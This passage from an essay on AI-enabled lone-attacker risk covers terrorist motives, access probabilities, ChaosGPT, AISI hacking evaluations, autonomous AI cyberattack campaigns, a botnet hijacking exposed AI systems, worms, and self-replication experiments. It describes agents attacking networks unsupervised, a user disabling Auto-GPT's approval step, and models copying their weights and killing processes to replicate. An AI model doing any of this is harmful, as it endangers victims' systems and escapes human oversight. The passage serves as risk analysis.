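| Person with a private grievance | The two Columbine High School killers (1999) | Revenge, with as many deaths as possible | Poorly, since few people would die directly |
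| Radical environmentalist | Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | An end to industrial civilisation | Well |
| Apocalyptic sect | Aum Shinrikyo | A final war that the faithful survive | Only if the disruption led to war |
| Negative utilitarian, who thinks morality is only about reducing suffering | No known attacker | An end to suffering, through the end of all life | Poorly |
| Rogue state | North Korea | Keeping or extending its power | Only if it kept control of the system |

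In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later sorted the same people by four goals instead of motive: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a worldwide war, and causing extinction. Sorting by goal suits the lone-attacker argument better, because a hostile program on a network is much more likely to damage civilisation than to kill everyone. The main concern is therefore people who hate the system, and there are probably more of them than people who want humanity to end. There are even more thieves and extortionists, but they need working banks, so they have little reason to launch a program that nobody can shut down.

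### What actual attackers were like

Torres describes types of people but does not count them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, is the best-documented case of a group that tried to bring on the apocalypse. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to start it and that he would emerge as a new Christ. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the sect turned to violence after Asahara failed to win a seat in parliament, and it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device to cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people (some counts give 12 or 14) and injuring thousands.

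Aum Shinrikyo had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, but it never made a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people (Rosenau, *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, 2001). Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The research drew on long interviews with key members, some of whom were on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

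Training an AI model takes skill, as growing bacteria does, while running a downloaded model is closer to following a recipe. Aum's failure is therefore only limited reassurance. Its members wanted a catastrophe and kept trying for years, but they lacked the kind of skill that a finished product can replace. However, Aum was a large organisation with laboratories, and it expected its own followers to survive.

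Attackers who worked alone or in pairs have had more modest aims or much weaker means. Kaczynski, a mathematician, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, but his bombs could not bring down industrial society, and he didn't expect them to. Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that could. The Columbine killers built 99 explosive devices and planted propane bombs in a cafeteria where 488 students were sitting. Those bombs failed to go off, but the pair murdered 13 people. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grudge over a zoning dispute, armored a bulldozer and spent two hours wrecking buildings with it in 2004. Some residents said he took care not to hurt anyone, and he was the only person who died.

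Torres believes that the Columbine killers, too, would have pressed a doomsday button. That may be true, but nobody can check. Pressing a button takes only a moment of rage, whereas a real attack takes preparation, during which people lose interest, get caught or change their minds.

### Where the word "deranged" misleads

Mental illness is only one of the six motives Bostrom lists for an attacker, and probably not the most important. Journalists often portray the attacker as insane, however. The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher’s newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) introduced Bostrom's paper by asking whether a "deranged lunatic" would soon be able to take the world hostage.

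Forensic psychiatrists distinguish between delusions and extreme overvalued beliefs. A delusion is usually private to the person who has it, comes with other signs of illness and often responds to treatment. A person with an extreme overvalued belief shares it with a religious, political or online group, defends it with relish and holds it more rigidly over time. Terrorists mostly fit the second description. Aum's members had adopted their leader's doctrine, and they were well enough to run laboratories.

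Most mass killers are not psychotic, and most people with a psychotic illness never seriously harm anyone. Researchers do find more mental illness among lone attackers than among members of terrorist groups, perhaps partly because groups turn away unstable recruits. But even if one adult in a hundred had a psychotic illness and such people were ten times as likely as others to attempt a catastrophic attack, they would make up only about 9% of the attackers. If everyone else's chance of trying were one in a million, theirs would be one in 100,000, so watching them all would put 99,999 harmless people under suspicion for each dangerous one.

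The word also makes the threat sound less serious than it is, because people imagine someone too confused to carry out a plan. Severe psychosis does tend to disrupt long, orderly planning, but a fanatic can stick to a plan for years.

### Motive and competence

People who could cause a catastrophe seldom want to. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that anyone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. He thinks ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. As exceptions, he names two lone actors, Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters, and notes that such cases become famous because they are so unusual.

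Amodei argues that the fact that many terrorists are fairly well educated doesn't show that skilled people are more inclined to attack. He would expect this pattern if only competent people can carry out a serious attack, since the incompetent never get far enough to be counted. As a made-up example, imagine a population of 100 million in which one million people have the skill for some attack. Each skilled person has a one in ten million chance of attempting it in a given year, while each of the others would have a one in a million chance if they knew how. Skilled people would then make one attempt every ten years on average, and every attacker on record would be an expert, even though experts are less inclined to attack than everyone else.

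Amodei fears that AI will supply the missing skill, making a "disturbed loner" as capable as an expert. In the made-up example, giving everyone the skill multiplies the number of capable people by 100 but the number of attempts by about 1,000, from one every ten years to 99 a year. The added attempts come from people who previously lacked the skill.

Amodei then raises what he calls the best objection to his own view: bad actors may not use a tool just because it exists. Most individual attackers are erratic. A biological attack might infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and is hard to aim at chosen victims. It may also take months of patient work, even with an AI giving instructions. Amodei calls these obstacles "very flimsy protection", because motives can change for no reason, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers are very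 patient, and a rare motive has to turn up only once. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

Computer attacks change the arguments on both sides of this dispute. A hacker doesn't risk infection and can pick targets, and using an AI agent that does the work itself takes far less patience than carrying out an AI adviser's instructions in a laboratory. But hacking is a poor way to kill people, and Amodei himself concentrates on biology partly because he considers cyberattacks much less likely to cause deaths. Someone who fantasizes about a massacre will probably choose another method. That leaves the people who want to break the system, and little is known about how many of them there are.

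AI may also remove a safeguard that Kallenborn and Ackerman consider very important, the difficulty of acting alone. They accept that among 8 billion people at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, but think a single person would find this much harder than a group would. A group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. The ambitions of groups that wanted it have "vastly outweighed" their capability. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the risk of terrorists causing an existential catastrophe extremely low in the near to medium term. But a person who can run a hundred AI agents no longer has to recruit people, who are often the ones who talk to the police.

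On balance, the objection is weaker for the future than it was for the past. It was sound while an attack required expertise, and it still holds to the extent that present models need a skilled person to direct them. Amodei is right that the need for skill offers less protection as models do more of the work. He has less evidence that many people are waiting to use them for attacks. He writes that attackers have already used language models, though not for biology, but he gives no examples. Criminals who want money have certainly taken up AI, which shows that the skill can reach people with ordinary motives, but this is weak evidence about people with extraordinary motives.

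### The arithmetic of access

Suppose that n people have access to a dangerous enough system, and that each has the same chance p of trying to cause a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one person does not try is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost the same factor. The table tests this by cutting n from a million to a thousand.

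| Yearly chance p that one person tries | Chance of an attempt, a million people | Chance of an attempt, a thousand people | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 0.01% | 950-fold |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 0.1% | 630-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | nearly 100% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | nearly 100% | 9.5% | 10-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6-fold |

Bengio is right when attempts are rare to begin with, at about one a year or fewer. When many people would try, the first several cuts in access only reduce the number of attempts from many to a few, so the chance of at least one hardly changes. A longer period also weakens the effect of a cut. At one in a million, the cut reduces the chance of an attempt within one year 630-fold, but within ten years only about 100-fold, from near certainty to 1%.

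Bengio's remark, however, is about catastrophes, which require an attempt to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ. Suppose p is one in 100,000 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Then ps is one in ten million, so the first row applies, and the cut reduces the risk 950-fold. His remark therefore holds even if many people try, provided that nearly all of them fail. It does not hold if attempts are common and usually work, but then only an extreme restriction would help at all.

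The number of attempts defenders have to deal with falls 1,000-fold in every row. In the last row it drops from a thousand a year to one, which makes their job much easier even though the chance of at least one attempt in a year is still 63%.

The sum gives everyone the same chance of trying, but the real risk depends on who keeps access. If a supplier vets its customers well, the remaining thousand are less likely to try than average, and the risk falls by more than the table shows. If the restriction stops only casual users, while determined ones steal a copy or lie about who they are, the risk falls by less. Trusted people also make mistakes. Torres imagines that only 500 people have a doomsday button and that each has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in a decade. The chance that at least one presses it is 99%.

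Nobody has measured p. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or other airborne biological weapons: Aum's programme and the 2001 anthrax letters. Two efforts in about twenty years, among perhaps 100,000 people with suitable training, would make p about one in a million. The 100,000 is a guess, secret efforts may have gone unnoticed, and hacking attracts different people than biological weapons do. If Kallenborn and Ackerman's "handful" means five people out of 8 billion, a random group of a million people has a 0.06% chance of including any of them. Both estimates are crude, and they differ more than a thousandfold, which is as large as the whole effect of the restriction Bengio describes.

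The people with access to the means may not include anyone who wants to destroy the world, even if somebody in a population of billions must want to. Bostrom accepts this, writing that it is not so alarming that a handful of people can launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million of those able to would choose to.

The value of p also changes over time. Amodei observes that mass murderers follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no new technology to explain the change. Bostrom likewise expects that one spectacular attack would give other people the idea. Attempts would then come in clusters, which makes quiet years more likely and bad years worse than the formula suggests. AI could also give more people a grievance. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that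 AI disrupts jobs, institutions and relationships, and that people harmed by an automated decision often can't find a person to hold responsible. It presents this as a theory of how conditions for violence arise and doesn't estimate how much violence will follow.

Bostrom's remedy relies on much more intensive policing. Ćirković, an astronomer who wrote a reply to him, proposes using deradicalisation to shrink the apocalyptic residual, the people who want a catastrophe. Halving their number would halve p, which would do about as much good as halving n, the number of people with access, because for small risks only the product of p and n matters. Deradicalisation also would not burden ordinary users, but it could not plausibly cut p a thousandfold.

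### ChaosGPT

Somebody has already given an AI the order that Bengio worries about. Auto-GPT, which turned ChatGPT into an agent, came out as free software at the end of March 2023. Its tools included web search and file storage. It normally waited for the user to approve each step, but users could switch off the approval requirement.

In early April an anonymous user switched it off and started a version called ChaosGPT, with instructions to be a destructive, power-hungry and manipulative AI. Its five goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. In a video of the run, the program searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found articles about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961, and saved notes on it. It started a second GPT agent to help with the research,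 but that agent refused to help with anything involving weapons. ChaosGPT also posted threats on Twitter.

ChaosGPT failed because it had no means of doing what its notes described. It could read about hydrogen bombs but had no way to obtain one, since its tools were little more than a search engine, some files and a social media account. Models of that period also lost track of long tasks and often repeated the same steps. ChaosGPT also depended on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI could have cut off its access at any time.

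Bengio calls the episode a joke "for now", and it was probably meant as one. It is weak evidence about how many people want to destroy humanity, since the user had good reason to think the experiment was harmless, and many people who would type such an order into a harmless program would not do so if they thought it could work. But someone tried within days of Auto-GPT's release, and Bostrom's list of motives includes just wanting to see what would happen. A capable agent that obeyed its instructions would do the same damage whether or not the person who typed them was serious.

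## How much hacking one person can do with AI

ChaosGPT failed because it lacked tools, but people can connect a newer model to software that scans, probes and breaks into computers. By the end of 2026, several attackers had done so. How much more hacking this lets one person do depends on which parts of a break-in the AI can handle and how reliably.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder first finds a target. Some choose an organisation and study what it has online, while others scan the internet for machines with a particular vulnerability and attack the ones they find. The intruder then breaks into a machine with an exploit, a stolen password or an email that tricks an employee. This often gives access only to an account with few permissions, so the intruder next acquires an administrator's powers and sets up a way to return. The intruder then moves through the network, looking for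 something worth stealing, encrypting or switching off.

Attackers now have software that runs a team of AI agents through all of these stages. Much of it comes from penetration testing, in which clients hire people to break into their systems and find the flaws before criminals do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, the agents plan and carry out everything from the first scan to the final objective, and adapt when a step fails. But they don't necessarily do every stage well. Google's analysts credit the software with finding and exploiting simple vulnerabilities, which most large organisations try to fix first.

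### How long a task a model can finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can finish alone. It sets self-contained exercises in which the model must find and exploit a weakness, and rates each exercise by how long a human expert would need. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

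In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before they answer. At the newer rate, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier rate.

Two models then beat even the faster trend. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly two years. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, and solved all six of AISI's tasks rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's longest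 task takes an expert 12 hours, so the institute could no longer measure how long a task either model could handle. It also didn't know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The estimates are based on limited human data. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. The trend looks fairly solid up to February, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from data on ordinary software tasks gathered by METR, a research nonprofit. The token limit makes models look weaker than they are, but a self-contained exercise tests only some of the skills that a real attack requires.

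### A simulated company network

A real intruder has to combine many such skills, so AISI also built two simulated company networks. An attack on one of them, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the difference between three and six. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attack on the other network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

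Once a model is fairly reliable at each step, a small further gain makes a long attack much more likely to work, which helps explain how models went so quickly from never finishing to finishing often. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish only 3% of its attempts. At 96.3% it would finish 30%, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%. Real steps aren't independent, because agents can retry them, but small gains still have a large effect.

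These networks were easier to attack than real ones because the model started with access to a machine inside, and nobody was defending the network. To see how much defenders might matter, suppose that the model would finish 60% of the time without defenders, and that defenders have a fixed chance of catching and ending the attack at each of the 32 steps.

| Chance of being caught at each step | Share of attacks completed | Completed attacks on 1,000 similar networks |
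|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 600 |
| 1% | 43% | 435 |
| 5% | 12% | 116 |
| 10% | 2% | 21 |

Even modest vigilance stops most attacks on a single network. But one person can set agents on many networks at once, and 21 companies is still a lot of victims. The last column probably overstates the attacker's success, because defenders who catch the first few attempts can warn the others. It is also calculated as if someone were watching every network, but many small organisations have no one doing this. AISI was adding active defences to its tests when it published these results.

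Cost would not stop many people. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks. Criminals resell stolen access to AI services at advertised prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, so 100 million tokens would cost between $10 and $2,500. The cheapest offers are presumably for weaker models. A lone attacker could not have downloaded a model as good as Mythos Preview that spring. AISI estimated in July that two open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, which put them level with the closed models of roughly December to March, just before Mythos Preview came out.

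### Making skilled attackers faster

The best-supported claim about AI and hacking is that AI speeds up attackers who are already skilled. In February 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly series on how attackers use AI, described attackers becoming more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By September, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thought one could assume that all attackers were using AI and had benefited from it (ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). That is an expert's judgement rather than a count, but specific cases support it.

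In one case, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud computing account and assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that the agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems. ITPro says agents also carried out the original break-in, whereas SiliconANGLE describes it as the attacker's own work. In both accounts, a person was in charge and the AI mainly added speed.

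Speed is especially valuable just after a software company publishes a fix. Anyone who compares the code before and after can see roughly where the flaw was, then attack customers who haven't installed the fix yet. Google says language models are good at this because they only have to study a limited set of material, such as the two versions of the code and the notes published with the fix, while finding a zero-day requires much broader analysis (NTN24, *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*). In August 2026 an attacker exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, four days after they were disclosed and hit hundreds of organisations. TechRadar reports that the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to draw up a list of targets, and went from first getting in to controlling a victim's network within minutes.

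In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit, which Google believed the group had used AI to develop. The exploit used a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool to bypass the second step of a login. The criminals planned to use it against many victims, but mistakes in their implementation probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw.

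The overall figures are harder to interpret because they cover all attackers, whether or not they used AI. Google counted 22 zero-days under attack in August 2026, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). August may have been exceptional, and the rise from eight to 11 is small. If AI had already made zero-days easy to find, the rise would probably have been steeper and lasted longer.

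Sceptics point out that most of these attacks rely on old weaknesses, and Google agrees. In its November report, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the company wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers using stolen passwords and machines whose owners haven't installed fixes. But Google thinks attackers can now exploit these weaknesses faster and more widely.

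If attackers don't need new flaws, as the sceptics argue, a lone attacker needs less skill and has a great many badly maintained machines to target. But an attack that uses only known flaws doesn't work on well-maintained machines, and it works on fewer machines as owners install the fix. A person relying on known flaws could cause widespread damage, but not take over networks in general. That would probably take a supply of zero-days, or stolen passwords for a large number of important systems.

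Much of what AI produces also doesn't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, published fixes for two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. Most did nothing, and AI had probably written them, but defenders still had to check them one by one.

### Attacks with nobody at the keyboard

AI attacks that run without people used to be extremely rare. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, once put a deliberately vulnerable machine, known as a honeypot, online to attract AI attackers. To tell AI from people, Palisade hid instructions that a language model might follow and a human would ignore. Kamlovskaya reports in *Autonomous AI hacking agents* that the honeypot recorded more than 8 million attempts at interaction in three months, of which eight, or about one in a million, may have come from AI.

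By the summer of 2026, researchers were documenting whole cyberattack campaigns. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model to hack autonomously. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* recounts that the attacker sent one instruction over Telegram and left the agent to choose its targets. The agent considered one product but found only 84 installations online and decided that probably none could be exploited. It then compared ten families of products by how many people used them and how severe their flaws were, and switched to a more promising one.

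In this real case, an AI found targets and judged which were worth attacking. But Unit 42 found that the attacks with confirmed impact came from the human, who was exploiting systems by hand at the same time. Leaving an agent unsupervised also means that nobody corrects its mistakes. This agent started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed its records and gave the researchers an unusually complete view of the operation.

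Agents can recover well from other kinds of error. The security company Sysdig analysed an intrusion it called JadePuffer, in which a language model wrote attack code full of notes on its own reasoning. The operation got in through a publicly known flaw, then searched for passwords and access keys for AI services. In a passage from The Register reposted on Slashdot, Sysdig's director of threat research says it went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

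Google's report of 16 November 2026 describes the most automated break-ins so far. Google's researchers found a server that the attackers had left open to the internet, running a group of AI agents called exploit_agent. The agents used several language models, some rented and some running locally. They watched for fixes to popular web applications, compared the old and new code to find the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it. The server also held stolen data, so the attackers had gone beyond experimenting. The victims seem to have included French media, entertainment and education websites.

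Google did not name a group or a state, but it inferred from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian. One comment was an instruction to put the keys for the AI services in the file and not in the chat. That sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user, so the operators may also have had AI help building the system, though this is only a guess from the wording. The size of the damage is also unclear. Arab48's *هل بدأ عصر الهجمات السيبرانية المؤتمتة بالكامل؟* (2026) notes that Google published neither the victims' names nor the total amount of stolen data.

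Journalists claimed more about the case than Google's findings support. Otto describes an attack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement, but the statement he quotes from Google Threat Intelligence Group says only that the attackers used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". For the later stages, such as exploring a victim's network and keeping access, the press accounts mention scripts on the server, which are ordinary programs that a person can run. Even the word "discovery" overstates what the agents did, because they started from a fix that someone else had already published.

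Google's forecast also fits the narrower reading. In September 2026 it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. In the November report, it expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within the next three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so it probably did not think one had already happened. The November case is best understood as the first known attack in which AI ran the two hardest early stages unattended, while people built the system, paid for or stole access to the models, and probably decided what to do with the results.

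Some sceptics suspect commercial motives behind the strong language. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* shows that Google advertised its own AI defence product alongside its warning that defenders can't keep up at human speed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that influential people in the White House and Silicon Valley have accused Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to bring in rules that would hurt smaller rivals. These are good reasons to distrust words like "autonomous" and "first" in a company's announcement, but weaker reasons to doubt the evidence behind it, such as servers and stolen data. Tests by AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, show that models can carry out long attacks unaided, at least where nobody is defending. The FBI also warned on 13 November that attackers had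 been using ARTEX, one of the penetration-testing frameworks, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and energy companies since at least August.

The attackers in these cases gave up secrecy to gain speed. Google found that the frameworks generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable marks in their code. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), published by Unit 42 a week later, similarly describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. Google expects attackers to become stealthier as the models improve.

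### The "Skynet" campaign

Whoever runs an autonomous attacker has to pay for its AI, unless it can use somebody else's. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described a campaign built around using other people's AI. That summer Symantec had put a decoy online that looked like a carelessly exposed AI system. An attacking agent found the decoy and sent it a full set of instructions, from which Symantec learned in detail how the operation worked. The operators had named the operation's unattended mode "Skynet", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

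TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes how the agent looked for AI systems that their owners had left open to the internet and added them to a botnet. Using computing that the victims paid for, the hijacked systems stole passwords and databases, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency for the attackers, and searched for more exposed systems. Symantec thought the operators had designed the campaign so that each break-in could fund the next.

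This comes closer than the other cases to the system in the lone-attacker argument, and one person could conceivably run it. But the agent recruited models that were already running and did not copy its own weights anywhere. The operators' instructions allowed it up to 100,000 steps without human approval, but that limit doesn't show how far it got. Symantec counted more than 127,000 requests to its decoy from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but didn't say how many attackers sent them or how many real victims Skynet had. Its goal was also ordinary theft, and criminals who live off hijacked machines have good reason to keep those machines running.

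Stolen AI access is a big business. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, handled cases in 2026 in which thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and up to $1 million before anyone stopped them. Such theft weakens the protection that comes from having to rent a model, since the thief pays nothing and the account is in another customer's name. Some protection remains because stolen access may not last. In one case described by Help Net Security, a botnet made millions of requests with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before the credentials stopped working.

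### Whether AI makes a beginner dangerous

These cases don't settle whether someone with no training in hacking can now do what used to take an expert, which is the most important question for the argument. A direct test would give a group of beginners the same targets, randomly assign half the group to use AI and the other half to use only the tools they had before, and compare the results. The difference between the two halves would be the uplift. AISI's tests don't include beginners, so they show what a model can do when experts have built the harness and chosen the task.

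Even so, the tests are relevant, because if a model can carry out 32 steps alone, the person who starts it doesn't need to know how to do any of them. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Google had warned that the technical threshold was falling, though Google had not yet widely seen mass attacks run by agents. The November report cites the "low barrier to entry" of the new frameworks as a reason to expect more attacks. Free software and written instructions do make it easier to start.

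Besides starting an agent, a beginner still has to find a model that will cooperate, connect it to its tools, avoid being traced and notice when the agent falsely reports success. For example, it took knowledgeable people to tell the hundreds of useless PHP exploits from the ones that worked. Agents are reducing this need for expertise too, since they can run an exploit and see whether it works. They don't yet do much to keep a beginner from getting caught, and a beginner would struggle to clean up the traces that current frameworks leave.

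Some of the known attackers look careless. The operators of exploit_agent left their server open, and the group with the zero-day probably spoiled its own attack. These mistakes are weak evidence that amateurs are already doing expert work, because skilled people make them too. Published cases will also include more than their share of careless attackers, since researchers learn most about those who leave their servers open. The espionage campaigns are weak evidence of what one person can do. Spies like those in a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and the China-linked group that Google found building its own attack framework, can usually count on colleagues, money and training.

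Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois who was not involved in these companies' reports, told the news agency AFP that the biggest current threat is people using AI to improve their hacking at scale, which he said is already happening. He was talking about malicious people in general, not beginners. On the evidence so far, an experienced criminal with AI can attack many more targets than before, and AI can run parts of an attack without supervision. An untrained person could plausibly get the same results, and this becomes more plausible as the models improve, but there is much less evidence for it.

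## AI programs that copy themselves from machine to machine

The Skynet agents recruited AI systems that were already running on other people's machines. The lone-attacker argument depends on a system that installs itself on new machines and keeps running without its owner. Ordinary programs have done that for decades, and a single student wrote the first one to disrupt the internet.

### Worms before AI

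On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that could break into machines in several ways, including by exploiting flaws in common software and trying a list of likely passwords. It reached roughly 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, although that figure began as a guess. Morris had not programmed the worm to destroy anything. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself even if the answer was yes, in case an administrator had faked that answer. Copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. A friend of Morris posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late to help. Administrators worked out their own fixes and removed the worm within days.

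So one person, without AI, has already released a self-copying program that he could not stop. Halstead and Righetti write in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) that individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, infecting anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder. Those earlier worms show that plenty of individuals will release one when they can, though probably far fewer of them wanted a catastrophe.

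The two most damaging worms came from states. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and two worms used them within two months. WannaCry, which the United States and Britain attribute to North Korea, encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of machines and disrupted British hospitals. It reached 150 countries, according to cleverhans, the website of a Toronto security research group. NotPetya, which the same governments attribute to Russia, was aimed at Ukraine but also crippled companies elsewhere. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya $10 billion. They think modest changes to the code could have raised either figure to around $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, stopped after seven hours because its makers had accidentally included a kill switch.

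Both worms depended on exploits that their makers had chosen in advance, and a fix had been available for months before either worm struck. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, conclude that repairing the fixed set of flaws a worm exploits has always been enough to interrupt its spread. This is slightly overstated, because NotPetya also collected passwords on infected machines and used them to get into repaired ones. Still, a conventional worm can use only the methods its maker gave it, so it can't infect a machine on which none of them works.

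### What a model adds and what it costs

A worm with a language model can examine each machine, find its weaknesses and write an attack to match. If the attack fails, the model can read the error message and try something else. The worm can therefore use weaknesses that no prepared exploit would cover, such as a badly configured web page or a password left in a file. Fixing one flaw no longer stops the worm, because the next machine probably has a different one.

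A worm that carries its own AI model is limited by the model's size. Few of the machines it reaches could run a model that hacks competently. Copying many gigabytes of weights takes time and produces traffic that a network's owner can notice. The model then has to analyze each target, which often takes a long time, while an ordinary worm sends the same exploit to every target in a fraction of a second.

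A worm's designer can avoid some of this by not copying the model's weights to every machine. Small machines can send prompts to a copy of the model on a larger machine, or to a commercial AI service through a stolen account, but defenders can then cut off the larger machine or the account. A worm that carried its own model would be the hardest kind to remove, and researchers have tried to build one in stages.

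### Copying without breaking in

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested only whether AI models could copy themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, which describes their December 2024 paper, they gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told them to replicate. Over ten trials, Meta's model produced a working copy of itself 50% of the time and Alibaba's 90%. The models dealt with obstacles in ways the researchers had not expected, such as stopping other programs that got in the way or restarting the system.

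Ten trials are too few to estimate the rates precisely. By a standard method for small samples, nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 60% and 98%, and five in ten with a rate between 24% and 76%. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* also pointed to statistical gaps and noted that the copies ran on a separate filesystem. The models did not have to break into anything. The experiment shows that one model can install another, which is roughly the work a competent technician does with a set of instructions.

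The Fudan group's second paper, from March 2025, reported a 70% success rate for Qwen2.5-32B, a model less than half the size of the earlier ones. But the group again gave the model access to the target machine, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. RepliBench, from Britain's AI Security Institute, instead tests the component skills separately, from obtaining computing power to keeping hold of it. The institute warned that a model could pass every component test and still fail to combine the skills.

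### Breaking in and copying the weights

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, the group behind the honeypot for AI attackers, tested hacking and copying together. They told an agent to break into a named server, find login details there, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The server had one flaw that was easy to exploit and enough computing power to run the model.

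| Model that did the work | Weights it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
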